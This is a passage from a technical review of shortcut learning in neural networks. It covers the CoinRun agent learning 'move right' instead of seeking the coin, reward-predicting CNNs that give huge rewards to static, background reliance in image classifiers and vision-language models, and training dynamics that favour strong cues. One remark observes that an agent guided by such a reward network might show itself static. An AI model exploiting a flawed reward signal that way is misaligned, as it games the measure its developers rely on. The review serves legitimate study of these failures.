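Testing the actor required a different experiment, because "go to the wall" and "move right" both leave the character pressed against the wall if it is solid, like the character Armstrong and colleagues watched. So the researchers made the end wall permeable. The character should stop at the wall if the actor had learned to go to it, but pass through and keep going if the actor had learned to move right. It went through in all 114 trials, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%.

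This is good evidence against an actor that heads for the wall, but "move right" needs some qualification. The actor must respond to what is on the screen, or it would run into the first monster. The experiment indicates that its general direction doesn't depend on a landmark at the end of the level. Training also never required it to stop there, because an ordinary level ends when the character reaches the coin, so continuing right was never a mistake.

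The two outputs had thus learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor moved the character out of the place that the critic rated highly, although both read from the same convolutional layers. Those layers must carry information about the end of the level, because the critic uses it. Someone who found that information inside the network could easily conclude that the actor was heading for the wall, which would be wrong. This also makes the agent a less straightforward case than the repainted houses, where Hoftijzer and colleagues' agent went to a place because of how it looked. The CoinRun actor may need no cue for its destination, only a habit that earned reward in every training level.

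### A network that only predicts the reward

An agent learns from its own successes, so it can develop a rule like "move right". Filan (2024) removed this complication in the doctoral dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* by training CNNs to predict CoinRun's reward directly rather than choose actions. Each network receives one frame from before an action and one from after it, and its label is the true reward, which is 10 if the character reached the coin in that step and 0 otherwise.

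The network had five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, each three pixels by three. Filan made it larger than the task seemed to need, so that lack of capacity would not explain any failure. After these layers, the usual averages and weighted sums produced a predicted reward for each possible action. Training compared the prediction for the action taken with the true reward.

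The data came from 9,925 attempts by an agent that already played well, and 93.6% of the attempts ended at the coin. Filan used 900,173 steps for training and 100,019 for testing. Only 0.93% of all steps carried a reward, since an attempt has at most one. The loss was the mean squared error, so a network that always guessed the average reward would score

100 × 0.0093 × (1 − 0.0093) ≈ 0.92

One network reached a test loss of 0.046 after 15 passes through the data, and another reached 0.038 after 40. Both losses were about 95% lower than guessing would give. Filan needed several attempts to get these results because the loss fell by very different amounts from run to run.

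Losses this low rule out the simplest shortcuts. In Filan's data, the coin was close enough to the character to be visible in about 4.4% of steps, roughly five times as often as there was a reward. A network that detected only whether the coin was in view, or only whether the end wall was, could at best predict the average reward for those frames, about 2, which would give a loss of roughly 0.7. The networks reached 0.046, so they must have distinguished the step in which the character arrives from the steps just before it.

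### Rearranging the scene

To find out how they did so, Filan edited by hand the frames from 16 real steps in which the character reached the coin. One set of edits moved the character and the coin left together. The other put the coin above the character, which jumped to reach it. The character reaches the coin in every edited scene, so the correct prediction is always 10. The table gives average predictions ± standard deviations.

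| Scene | Network trained for 15 passes | Network trained for 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 9.7 ± 0.6 |
| Character and coin moved left | 6.0 ± 3.3 | 7.6 ± 2.6 |
| Coin above character | 0.15 ± 0.51 | 0.3 ± 1.1 |

Moving the character and coin to the left puts them further from the wall, but also in a different part of the image. Either change could explain the drop in the middle row, so it doesn't prove that the networks use the wall. The game's camera keeps the character at the centre, so in training the networks had only seen the coin collected near the middle of the frame. Filan's networks pad the image at its borders, so they could have learned to use position, as Kayhan and van Gemert's did. The drop was also partial, and the large standard deviations mean that it varied a good deal from scene to scene.

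In the bottom row, the predictions fell almost to zero even though the character and the coin were touching. Filan had moved only those two, so the end wall should still have been there. A network that responded mainly to the wall would have kept its prediction high, and so would one that detected that the character had reached the coin. The networks seem to have learned something narrower than either, perhaps the particular arrangement in which a character meets a coin at ground level. Filan notes that they may instead have been sensitive to the coin's height above the ground or to the character's unusual height in the image.

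Filan had earlier tried a wider range of edits on a smaller network, which saw a single frame and the chosen action. The edits included extending the platform past the coin so that no wall stood at the end, deleting the coin, deleting the character, replacing the coin with an enemy, filling the screen with coins, and painting large areas of background in the coin's colours. Most did not fool the network, and Filan lists removing the wall and removing the coin among the edits that did not appear to succeed.

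If so, the smaller network still predicted a reward for a coin with no wall behind it, and predicted none for a wall with no coin in front of it. A network that had learned the wall as a shortcut would be expected to do the opposite. The evidence is weak, because Filan gives no scores for these edits and writes only that "most" of them failed, and the smaller network may not have worked in the same way as the two main ones. Still, these are the only edits in the study that separate the wall from the coin, and they suggest that the smaller network responded to the coin.

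The coin is a more precise cue than the wall for the reward network, which has to identify the exact step of arrival, when the character touches the coin. Training treated the wall and the coin as equally good cues for the agent, which never had to recognise the moment of arrival because the game ended the level for it.

### Noise worth more than a coin

Filan also used feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to activate a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. Filan chose the predicted reward. If the network responded to a character touching a coin, the resulting image might have shown something similar.

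Starting from noise, the optimisation produced pairs of frames covered in irregular patches, in the same places in both frames, that turned from pink to cyan. The predicted rewards were between 200 and 1,200, in a game where the maximum is 10. The change of colour was not enough by itself, since a plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one did not get a high prediction. The overall proportions of colours were not enough either, since the predictions dropped to between about 2 and 18 when Filan scrambled the pixels of the optimised images.

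Starting from a real scene with the character at the coin was more informative. As the procedure raised the prediction from about 10 to 50 after 8 steps and to 1,401 after 128, a fuzzy mass formed around the character and the coin and spread until it filled the frame. Because the camera is centred on the character, the mass might have formed in the middle of the image whatever was there. Filan repeated the procedure on the edited scenes in which the character and coin stood off to one side, and the mass formed around them again. These pictures, like the edits, suggest that the networks respond to the area around the character and coin, not to the wall.

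The optimised images looked so much like static that Filan tried random pixels. The network trained for 15 passes predicted an average reward of 7.3 when the two frames were different random images and 9.9 when they were the same one. The network trained for 40 passes predicted 40.1 and 70.5. Although the 40-pass network had the better test score, it was much further off on noise, and its average predictions for static were up to seven times the coin's reward. Filan points out that if an agent guided by such a network found a way to show itself static, it might do that instead of anything useful.

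### Looking for the distance

A sensible way to predict the reward is to work out how far the character is from the coin and check whether that distance is close to zero. Filan looked for the distance with probes, which are simple models trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. Each probe averaged a layer's outputs over the image and predicted the distance as a weighted sum of those averages.

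The probes did best on the third of the five convolutional layers. For steps in which the coin was visible, the squared error was 0.86 for one network and 0.88 for the other, about half the 1.83 from always guessing the mean distance. In the last layer, from which the network computes its answer, the errors were 1.82 and 1.83, so the probes there learned nothing useful. Probes for the square and the inverse of the distance were also inconclusive.

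Filan concludes that the networks lack a good linear representation of the distance. Filan also argues that they can't be both representing the distance and using it properly, since the distance alone would have been enough to get the scenes with the raised coin right. The second argument is stronger, because a network could store the distance in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A network could also manage without the distance, since predicting this reward only requires telling contact from no contact.

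To test the first of these possibilities, Filan built a control task. Networks were shown pictures of six coloured dots and had to predict the average distance between dots of the same colour, which they can hardly do without representing distances in some form. Even there, the best probes removed only about half the error of guessing. A similarly poor result on CoinRun is therefore weak evidence that the networks don't represent the distance. However, distances generally became easier to read in later layers of the dot networks, whereas in the CoinRun networks they were easiest to read in the middle layers and could no longer be read by the end.

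### Training on the mistakes

Filan finally tried to repair the networks by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a network gets badly wrong and adding them to the training data with the correct label. Filan repeatedly generated images with a high predicted reward and trained the network to give them a reward of 0. Training was unstable in most attempts. One possible reason is that squared error is very large when the prediction is in the hundreds, so a few such images can outweigh the rest of a batch. However, switching to a loss that penalizes large errors less did not help in early trials.

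One run partly worked. From the fifth of ten passes onwards, Filan added new images equal to 0.1% of the training set in each pass, making each one by altering a real high-reward scene for 16 steps. Filan also limited how far any one batch could move the weights. The resulting network almost always predicted about 0 for random pixels. It predicted about 21 for newly generated images of the same kind as the added ones, compared with about 100 for the network trained for 15 passes. But its test loss was 0.109, more than twice that of the earlier networks.

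The network's predictions were all worse than before, averaging 8.9 for the original 16 scenes, 4.6 when the character and coin had moved left, and 0.03 when the coin was above the character. The distance was also harder to read with probes, whose error was 1.22 at best where the coin was visible. Filan suggests that the higher loss may be part of the reason. The labels may be another cause. The procedure assumed that none of the generated images showed a character reaching a coin, but each had started as a scene in which one probably did, and some from the end of training still contained yellow pixels where the coin had been and a bluish-white smear resembling the character. Training the network to assign such images a reward of 0 may have led it to give less weight to some of the evidence it should have used.

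## How much do image classifiers rely on the background?

Hoftijzer and colleagues chose the colours of their walls, and CoinRun's designers put every coin beside a wall. In ordinary photographs, objects also tend to appear with particular backgrounds, though nobody planned it. A classifier may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, for example, but one such picture can't show how much backgrounds matter in general. Measuring that requires separating objects from backgrounds in thousands of photographs.

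### Cutting objects out of photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They merged related classes into nine groups: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

Many ImageNet photographs come with a rectangle marking the object. To make background-only images, the researchers removed everything inside the rectangle and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the background. To put an object on a new background, they cut it out with a program that traces its outline and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. That photograph came from the object's own group, a random group, or the next group in a fixed order.

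Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly. Backgrounds therefore contain a good deal of information about the label, but this doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses it. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks trained on whole photographs.

| Test images | Trained on the nine groups | Trained on all of ImageNet |
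|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from its own group | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 75.6% | 76.3% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which lower accuracy by themselves, but both kinds of pasted image have these flaws. The difference in accuracy between them, 14.3 points for the first network and 6.0 for the second, therefore measures the effect of the background. Across all the designs Xiao and colleagues tested, this difference was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine groups and 6 to 14 for those trained on all of ImageNet. They could not explain why the latter depended less on backgrounds. Training on finer classes reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and training on more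 images hardly changed it.

The first network correctly classified 84.1% of the objects when they were shown alone on black, so a random background lowered its accuracy more than removing the background did. It scored 71.2% with backgrounds from the next group, which always matched a wrong answer.

The background-only scores are harder to interpret because the filled rectangle can reveal the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, scored about 23% on these images. The 17.8% in the table is therefore weak evidence that the second network uses backgrounds.

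Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many photographs a network can classify only with the help of the background. A network trained on a smaller set got about 35% of photographs right in their original form but wrong when the object was pasted onto a random background. This is probably an overestimate, because pasting objects even onto backgrounds from the same group lowered the network's accuracy from 86.0% to 73.8%, and a random background can mislead as well as fail to help. The original background misled the network in only about 3% of photographs, which it got right once the background was random.

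Choosing the most harmful background for each object caused far more errors than the average background did. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tested made the network answer with the background's group. This figure shows what an adversary could do, and it is higher than the error rate a user should expect. The single most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

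### More accurate networks

Xiao and colleagues compared networks of different accuracy on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones were better both at recognizing objects and at using backgrounds. More accurate networks scored higher on background-only images, but their scores on pasted objects rose faster, and the difference between their scores with matching and random backgrounds tended to shrink. MobileNet-v3, a small network with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, lost 13.6 points when the background was random, while ResNet-50, with 77.6% accuracy, lost 6.0.

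Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks. When a white patch covered the object, ResNet-18 still picked the right class out of 1,000 for 0.89% of images, and the most accurate network they list did so for 5.88%. When they kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, every network did worse, but the more accurate ones lost less. Some of the success with covered objects may come from objects that were left visible. The rectangles that mark objects in ImageNet sometimes miss one, such as one ant among several, and a stronger network would be better at spotting it.

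The two trends are compatible. A network that extracts more information from every part of an image will classify images more accurately from the background alone, but it will also get more from the object, so a wrong background will affect its predictions less.

### Searching for misleading features

Pasted images show that backgrounds matter, but not which part of a background a network responds to. Nobody can guess every cue for 1,000 classes in advance, so two groups of researchers started from the features inside trained networks.

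Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the fact that a class's score is a weighted sum of features. For each class i, they averaged each feature j over the training images that the network assigned to that class, and multiplied the average by the feature's weight:

importance(i, j) = r̄ⱼ(i) · wᵢⱼ

They kept the five features with the highest values. The network was "robust", meaning it was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pixels. Feature visualisation on ordinary networks often produces static, like Filan's images, but on robust networks it tends to produce shapes people can recognise.

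For each feature, five paid workers on Mechanical Turk then judged whether it belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, attribution maps for those photographs, and versions altered to activate the feature more. A majority of the workers placed 160 of the 1,160 features outside the main object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature. Singla and Feizi deliberately included classes with very high and very low accuracy, so these figures are not an estimate for all of ImageNet.

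One test of whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on these features was to add noise to the image regions that the features responded to. The network correctly classified 95.4% of the test images of drakes (male ducks). Noise over spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The difference was smaller for most classes, and on average across all classes, noise over spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise over the objects themselves.

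This test shows that the network responds to the water, but it doesn't show that water alone would make it predict "drake". In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for cues that are enough on their own to produce a prediction. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers a class when no object of that class is in the image.

Their search also starts from the weighted sum. For every training image of a class, they list how much each feature adds to the class's score. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main ways in which a set of such lists varies. The score of class k for image x becomes

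fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + constant

where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l. Because the components describe how images of a class differ from one another, they tend to pick out subgroups. One component for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%.

For each component, the researchers synthesised an image by feature visualisation, starting from plain grey. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to that class most confidently. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder may be enough for the network to predict the bird's class. One person inspected the results for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked them. This left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

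The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the cue without the object. They ranked nine million pictures from a public collection by how strongly each activated the component, and searched Flickr for hummingbird feeders. They found photographs of feeders with no hummingbird that four networks all classified as hummingbirds. Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still classified them as hummingbirds, although "bee" was an available class. Similarly, photographs of graffiti were classified as freight cars, and photographs of eucalyptus leaves as koalas.

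These are unedited photographs, so rough edges and noise can't explain the errors. In ImageNet's training images, hummingbird feeders appeared only with the label "hummingbird", so training never penalised associating feeders with that label.

The researchers selected photographs that fooled the networks, so the examples prove that the error exists but not how often it happens. The same is true of their test set, Spurious ImageNet. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, and every photograph had fooled at least two of the four networks. A network's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a picture of the class than for a picture of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means the network separates the two kinds of picture no better than chance. A large CNN called ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first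 trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues, including bird feeders, are classes themselves. The best networks with the usual 1,000 classes scored about 0.92.

### Rendered mugs and real ones

A photograph of a feeder differs from a photograph of a hummingbird in many ways. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) gained more control in *3DB* by rendering 3D models of objects in realistic surroundings. They could then change an object's background, viewpoint, size or surface without changing anything else.

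Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings and showed the pictures to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The network did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor and city scenes. It should have done best indoors if it relied on the places where mugs are usually found. The researchers suggest that clutter was the problem, since accuracy tended to be lower when the background had more edges. Busy scenes also contain cues for other classes. By a pond, the network's second most common answer was "birdhouse", though there was no birdhouse in the scene. But clutter can't be the full explanation, because the network recognised the same mug in only 13.4% of renderings on plain white.

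A cue can also be inside the object. The network did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, and mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the researchers rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, water and milk. The network's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and more water shifted its predictions towards "bucket".

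To check whether the rendering caused such failures, the researchers rebuilt some of the scenes in a real room. For each object, they picked five renderings that the network classified correctly and five that it got wrong, arranged the physical object to match, and photographed it. The network's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. All the photographs were taken in one studio, so they are stronger evidence for the renderings in general than for the results on particular backgrounds.

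### Confident answers from scraps

Some networks also rely on image details that, unlike a feeder or a cup of coffee, mean little to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found networks that made confident predictions from scraps of images in which people could see almost nothing. They call this overinterpretation.

Their method covers up an image pixel by pixel, each time choosing the pixel whose loss least reduces the network's confidence. It then finds a minimal set of pixels S that still satisfies

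f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the network's confidence in class c, x_S is the image with everything outside S covered, and τ is a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. A network that classified 92.5% of the whole images correctly did equally well on scraps containing 5% of the pixels. Four people who tried 100 such scraps were right 19.2% of the time.

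The comparison is unfair to the people because the method chose each scrap to preserve the network's answer. One network classified 94.8% of its own scraps correctly, but another network of the same design, trained on whole images, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on scraps alone, and these also reached about 92.5% accuracy. But the method uses the whole image to decide which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may reveal the first network's answer. Networks trained on randomly chosen scraps, which avoid this problem, were right about half the time, five times the rate expected from guessing. Tiny parts of these images therefore carry information about the label, though perhaps less than the 92.5% accuracy suggests.

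On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed about 9% of an image's pixels, on average, to classify it with 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, most of these pixels were on the plate and the table, and in pictures of street signs they were in the sky. Many were along the image's borders, but their location depends partly on the method used to find them. On CIFAR-10, the faster version of this method, the one used for ImageNet, found more pixels near the edges than the slower version.

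A set of pixels can be enough for a network to classify an image without being all that the network uses. The network that recognised a pizza from its plate might also have recognised the pizza by itself. The method is still useful for finding possible failures. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* gives the example of a self-driving car that may stop where it shouldn't if a tree branch is enough for its network to detect a stop sign with high confidence.

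### When context is good evidence

People also use context, often rightly. Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Neuhaus and colleagues likewise don't count every use of a spurious feature as harmful.

Probability theory gives a way to tell good use from bad. If the appearance of an object doesn't depend on its background within a class, then

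P(class | object, background) ∝ P(class) · P(object | class) · P

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common, and a lake is 20 times as likely to appear behind a waterbird as behind a landbird. If a photo shows a lake and a clear view of a bird that favours "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the combined evidence favours "landbird" by 50 to 1. If the bird is blurry and favours "landbird" by only 2 to 1, the combined evidence favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1. A classifier that ignored the lake would make more mistakes on blurry photos like this.

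Using the background is an error when it overrides clear evidence from the object. Labelling the empty feeder a hummingbird is such an error, because nothing in the picture looks like a hummingbird. A network that classifies 44% of backgrounds correctly with the object removed has not made an error, because the background was its only evidence. The drop in accuracy on random backgrounds falls between these cases. Most objects in ImageNet are easy for people to recognise, which is why Xiao and colleagues think their networks relied on backgrounds more than people do. But some of the cut-out objects must have been unclear, and a wrong answer was reasonable for those.

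Even a network that weighs the evidence perfectly uses the frequencies in its training data. If it is used where landbirds often stand beside lakes, the factor of 20 is wrong, so its answers will be wrong too.

### Vision-language models

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested networks with a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* that most test images match common sense, so a model can do well by relying on which things usually appear together. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that tests often report only overall error rates, which don't separate answers based on the object from answers based on the background.

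*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested reliance on the background by changing the question instead of the picture. It started with 50 questions about whether an object was present. If the object was present, the paper replaced it in the question with another object in the picture that fitted the scene less well. For a baseball field, a question about a baseball bat became one about a vehicle. If the object was absent, the replacement was another absent object that fitted the scene better. For a field with a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep. On a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 50, GPT-5's score fell from 100 to 61, and that of the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 98 to 58.

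Fifty hand-made questions are a small sample, and scores were higher on the full test of 2,000 questions, at 78.6 for GPT-5 and 79.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and reported 11% of the plausible but absent ones. The unexpected objects tended to be small, which makes them harder to see. But size doesn't explain the whole effect, since GPT-5 found 94% of large objects on an older test with ordinary questions and 84% on this one. The test may be especially hard for GPT-5 because Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which objects were unexpected, based on a list of the other objects in the scene.

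*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used unaltered photographs. For each kind of object, a language model proposed things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly each thing was visible. The researchers then compared the tested model's answers on the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and kept the thing with the largest effect. The table shows their results on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, including results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026.

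| Model | Object found, cue present | Object found, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

On these photographs, the newer Qwen model depended less on the cues than the older one. On a set of ImageNet classes, it depended on them more, and falsely reported the object in 18.8% of images with the cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because the figures describe the strongest cue found for each object, not a typical one, and photographs without the cue may be harder in other ways. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for falsely reporting a bird was a feeder.

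In a third test, reported in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for those in which a misleading cue was to blame, such as an umbrella that led the model to call a sunny day rainy. They found 124 such cues and generated ten new images for each. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. Guessing would have given 40.7%. The score was low partly because the researchers kept only cues that had clearly hurt at least one of three strong models. Backgrounds were only one of several kinds of cue. The most common was a visually dominant object that drew the answer away from the thing the question was about.

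The selection started from 55,911 questions, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then screened these errors, and people confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of them, or about 1.7%. This is a rough estimate of the share of mistakes that such cues cause in ordinary use. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4o may have screened out some genuine cases. When Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the generated images, it learned to resist new misleading cues, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%. The drop would make sense if the same kinds of cue usually point to the right answer.

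## Why does training favour a wall or floor over the object?

In many of the cases so far, the network relied on the background even though the object was a good cue. A classifier with only two weights shows how ordinary training can cause this.

### Two cues, two weights

Suppose a classifier must tell apart two kinds of object, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It receives one number for the wall, 3y, and one for the object, y. Both always indicate the right label, but the wall's signal is three times as strong. Size alone could cause this difference, because for a classifier with a separate weight for every pixel, a colour that fills nine times as many pixels acts like a single cue three times as strong.

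The classifier adds up its two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and answers +1 if the total f is positive. Its loss on an example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), which is small when f is large and has the right sign. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes them by

η · p · (y·x_wall, y·x_object)

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. The bracket equals (3, 1) for every example, whichever label it has. Every step therefore moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and they keep that ratio however long training lasts.

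In a conflict test, the object belongs to class +1 and the wall to class −1, so the object's input is +1 and the wall's is −3. With a weight of 1 for the object and 3 for the wall, the object contributes +1 and the wall −9, so the classifier predicts the wall's class. The wall's strength counts twice because it leads to a larger weight in training, and that weight then multiplies a larger input.

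### A few counterexamples

Now reverse the wall cue in 2% of the training examples. The first step is still mostly towards the wall:

0.98 × (3, 1) + 0.02 × (−3, 1) = (2.88, 1)

But only the object now gives the right answer every time. A common way to compare rules that classify everything correctly is by their margin, the lowest value of yf on any training example, for weights of a fixed overall size. On ordinary examples yf is w_object + 3w_wall, and on the exceptions it is w_object − 3w_wall. Any weight on the wall lowers one of the two, so the maximum-margin solution gives the wall no weight.

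Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this kind of training turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution whenever some weighted sum classifies every example correctly, but very slowly. After t steps, the remaining difference in direction typically shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t, so the loss can be close to zero long before the weights are close to the maximum-margin direction.

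In the two-weight example with a step size of 0.1, the model classifies the ordinary examples correctly after one step, but it gets the exceptions wrong until about step 700. The wall's weight then settles near 0.65 while the object's keeps growing. The object's weight takes more than 20,000 steps to reach ten times the wall's, and about 15 million to reach twenty times.

The exceptions matter little at first because ordinary examples outnumber them 49 to 1. As the classifier becomes confident about the ordinary examples, their p falls towards zero, and the exceptions account for more of each step. At step 500, the classifier is 98% accurate but still follows the wall. Without any exceptions, extra training would change nothing. The effect of the exceptions fits the result in CoinRun, where placing 2% of coins at random removed most of the failures, although the CoinRun network is far more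 complicated.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same arrangement of two cues and showed that the delay grows as exceptions become rarer. To look for the effect in neural networks, they added an artificial cue to a set of images, using each image once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the added cue. The imbalance must therefore have increased this reliance by changing the course of training.

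The delay also depends on the training procedure. Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that the delay becomes much shorter if the step size grows to compensate for the shrinking gradients.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-weight classifier can fit the exceptions only by using the object. A network that sees whole images can also fit them by memorising their incidental details.

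Nagarajan and colleagues explain why the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that achieve a given margin, can rely partly on the background. They observed that fitting more images takes larger weights. Classifying most images by the background and fitting only the few exceptions separately can therefore take less total weight than fitting every image by the object.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports this outcome in a task where one feature predicted the label perfectly. The trained model still used the shortcut to classify the ordinary examples, and it overfitted the exceptions. Its final training loss was about one billionth, so training had not become stuck. Longer training corrects the two-weight classifier, but here training approaches a faulty solution.

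### Gradient starvation

The wall also slows down learning about the object. Each weight's step is proportional to p, which is small once the wall has made the classifier confident. In the version with no exceptions, the object's weight is 0.69 after 1,000 steps, compared with 4.57 without the wall. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) analysed how it can cause a network to learn some predictive features and miss others.

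One remedy from that work penalises large outputs to stop the classifier becoming ever more confident. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used it to test how much of the problem comes from confidence and margins. They trained a small network on four clusters of points, where the shortcut separated the larger clusters. As the penalty grew, the boundary between the classes moved towards the one that squared-error loss produces, which still favoured the larger clusters.

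For linear networks trained with squared error, they derived the weight that each cluster's direction receives when the cluster centres are at right angles:

w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from the origin, and σ² is the average scatter within clusters. If m is 1 and scatter is high, with σ² also 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32, and one with 2.5% gets 0.024. If σ² is 0.01 instead, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. Scatter within clusters and unequal cluster shares can therefore favour a shortcut even when training has fully converged and no cue is starved.

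### Equally good cues

Unequal numbers of examples alone would not explain why a network favours one of several cues that each predict the label perfectly. The 3D Shapes dataset helps show how researchers test this. Each image shows one object in a simple room. TensorFlow's catalogue lists ten floor colours, ten wall colours, ten object colours, eight sizes, four shapes and fifteen orientations. Every combination appears once, which makes 480,000 images.

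To test whether a network uses the wall or the shape, a researcher would choose four wall colours and pair each with a different shape. That leaves 48,000 training images, in which the other four properties vary freely and either cue gives the right answer. The 12 unused pairings provide 144,000 test images in which the two cues give different answers. For example, if cubes always had a red wall in training, a network that calls a sphere in front of a red wall a cube is using the wall. A network that used only the wall would identify the shape correctly in a quarter of all 16 pairings.

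Two studies have used the dataset's walls and floors for other purposes. *How are linear representations learned?* let the wall and floor colours vary freely while training networks on red and blue cubes and spheres. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) drew wall, floor and object colours at random from one half of the range for training and tested on colours from the other half. Neither study offers the wall as an alternative cue to the object, so neither can show which one a network would use.

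Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran the equal-cue test on DSprites, a set of flat shapes on a black background. Colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly in training. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, and repeated each experiment ten times. All three relied almost entirely on colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly on size.

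On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these fully explained the networks' accuracy on the training combinations, so they were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by how many weight settings use each cue. They took a ResNet that used a particular cue, shifted its weights at random, and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. A network that had used colour returned to colour even after a large shift. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation switched to colour as the shifts grew. Solutions that use colour thus seem to take up much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end in one.

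They attribute the size of that region to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Earlier theory puts a limit on the probability that random weights produce a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Since nobody can compute K exactly, the researchers looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise each cue. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 parameters could not memorise orientation. This order matches the ResNet's order of preference.

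The match is less independent than it looks, since the experiment measures simplicity by what a ResNet can easily fit. The formula also concerns random weights, whereas training follows the gradient. A trained network may use a simple cue because it learns that cue quickly. Researchers disagree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including a short description, a pattern that varies slowly, and a feature that a probe can read before training.

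Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) used *DiagViB-6*, a similar test set with six properties, and found that networks could learn from rare counterexamples when the same pairings later appeared in the test. They benefited much less when the counterexamples used different pairings from the test. Similarly, showing a network 3D Shapes cubes in front of several wall colours may not stop it from using the wall to recognise spheres.

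### Predictive cues and available cues

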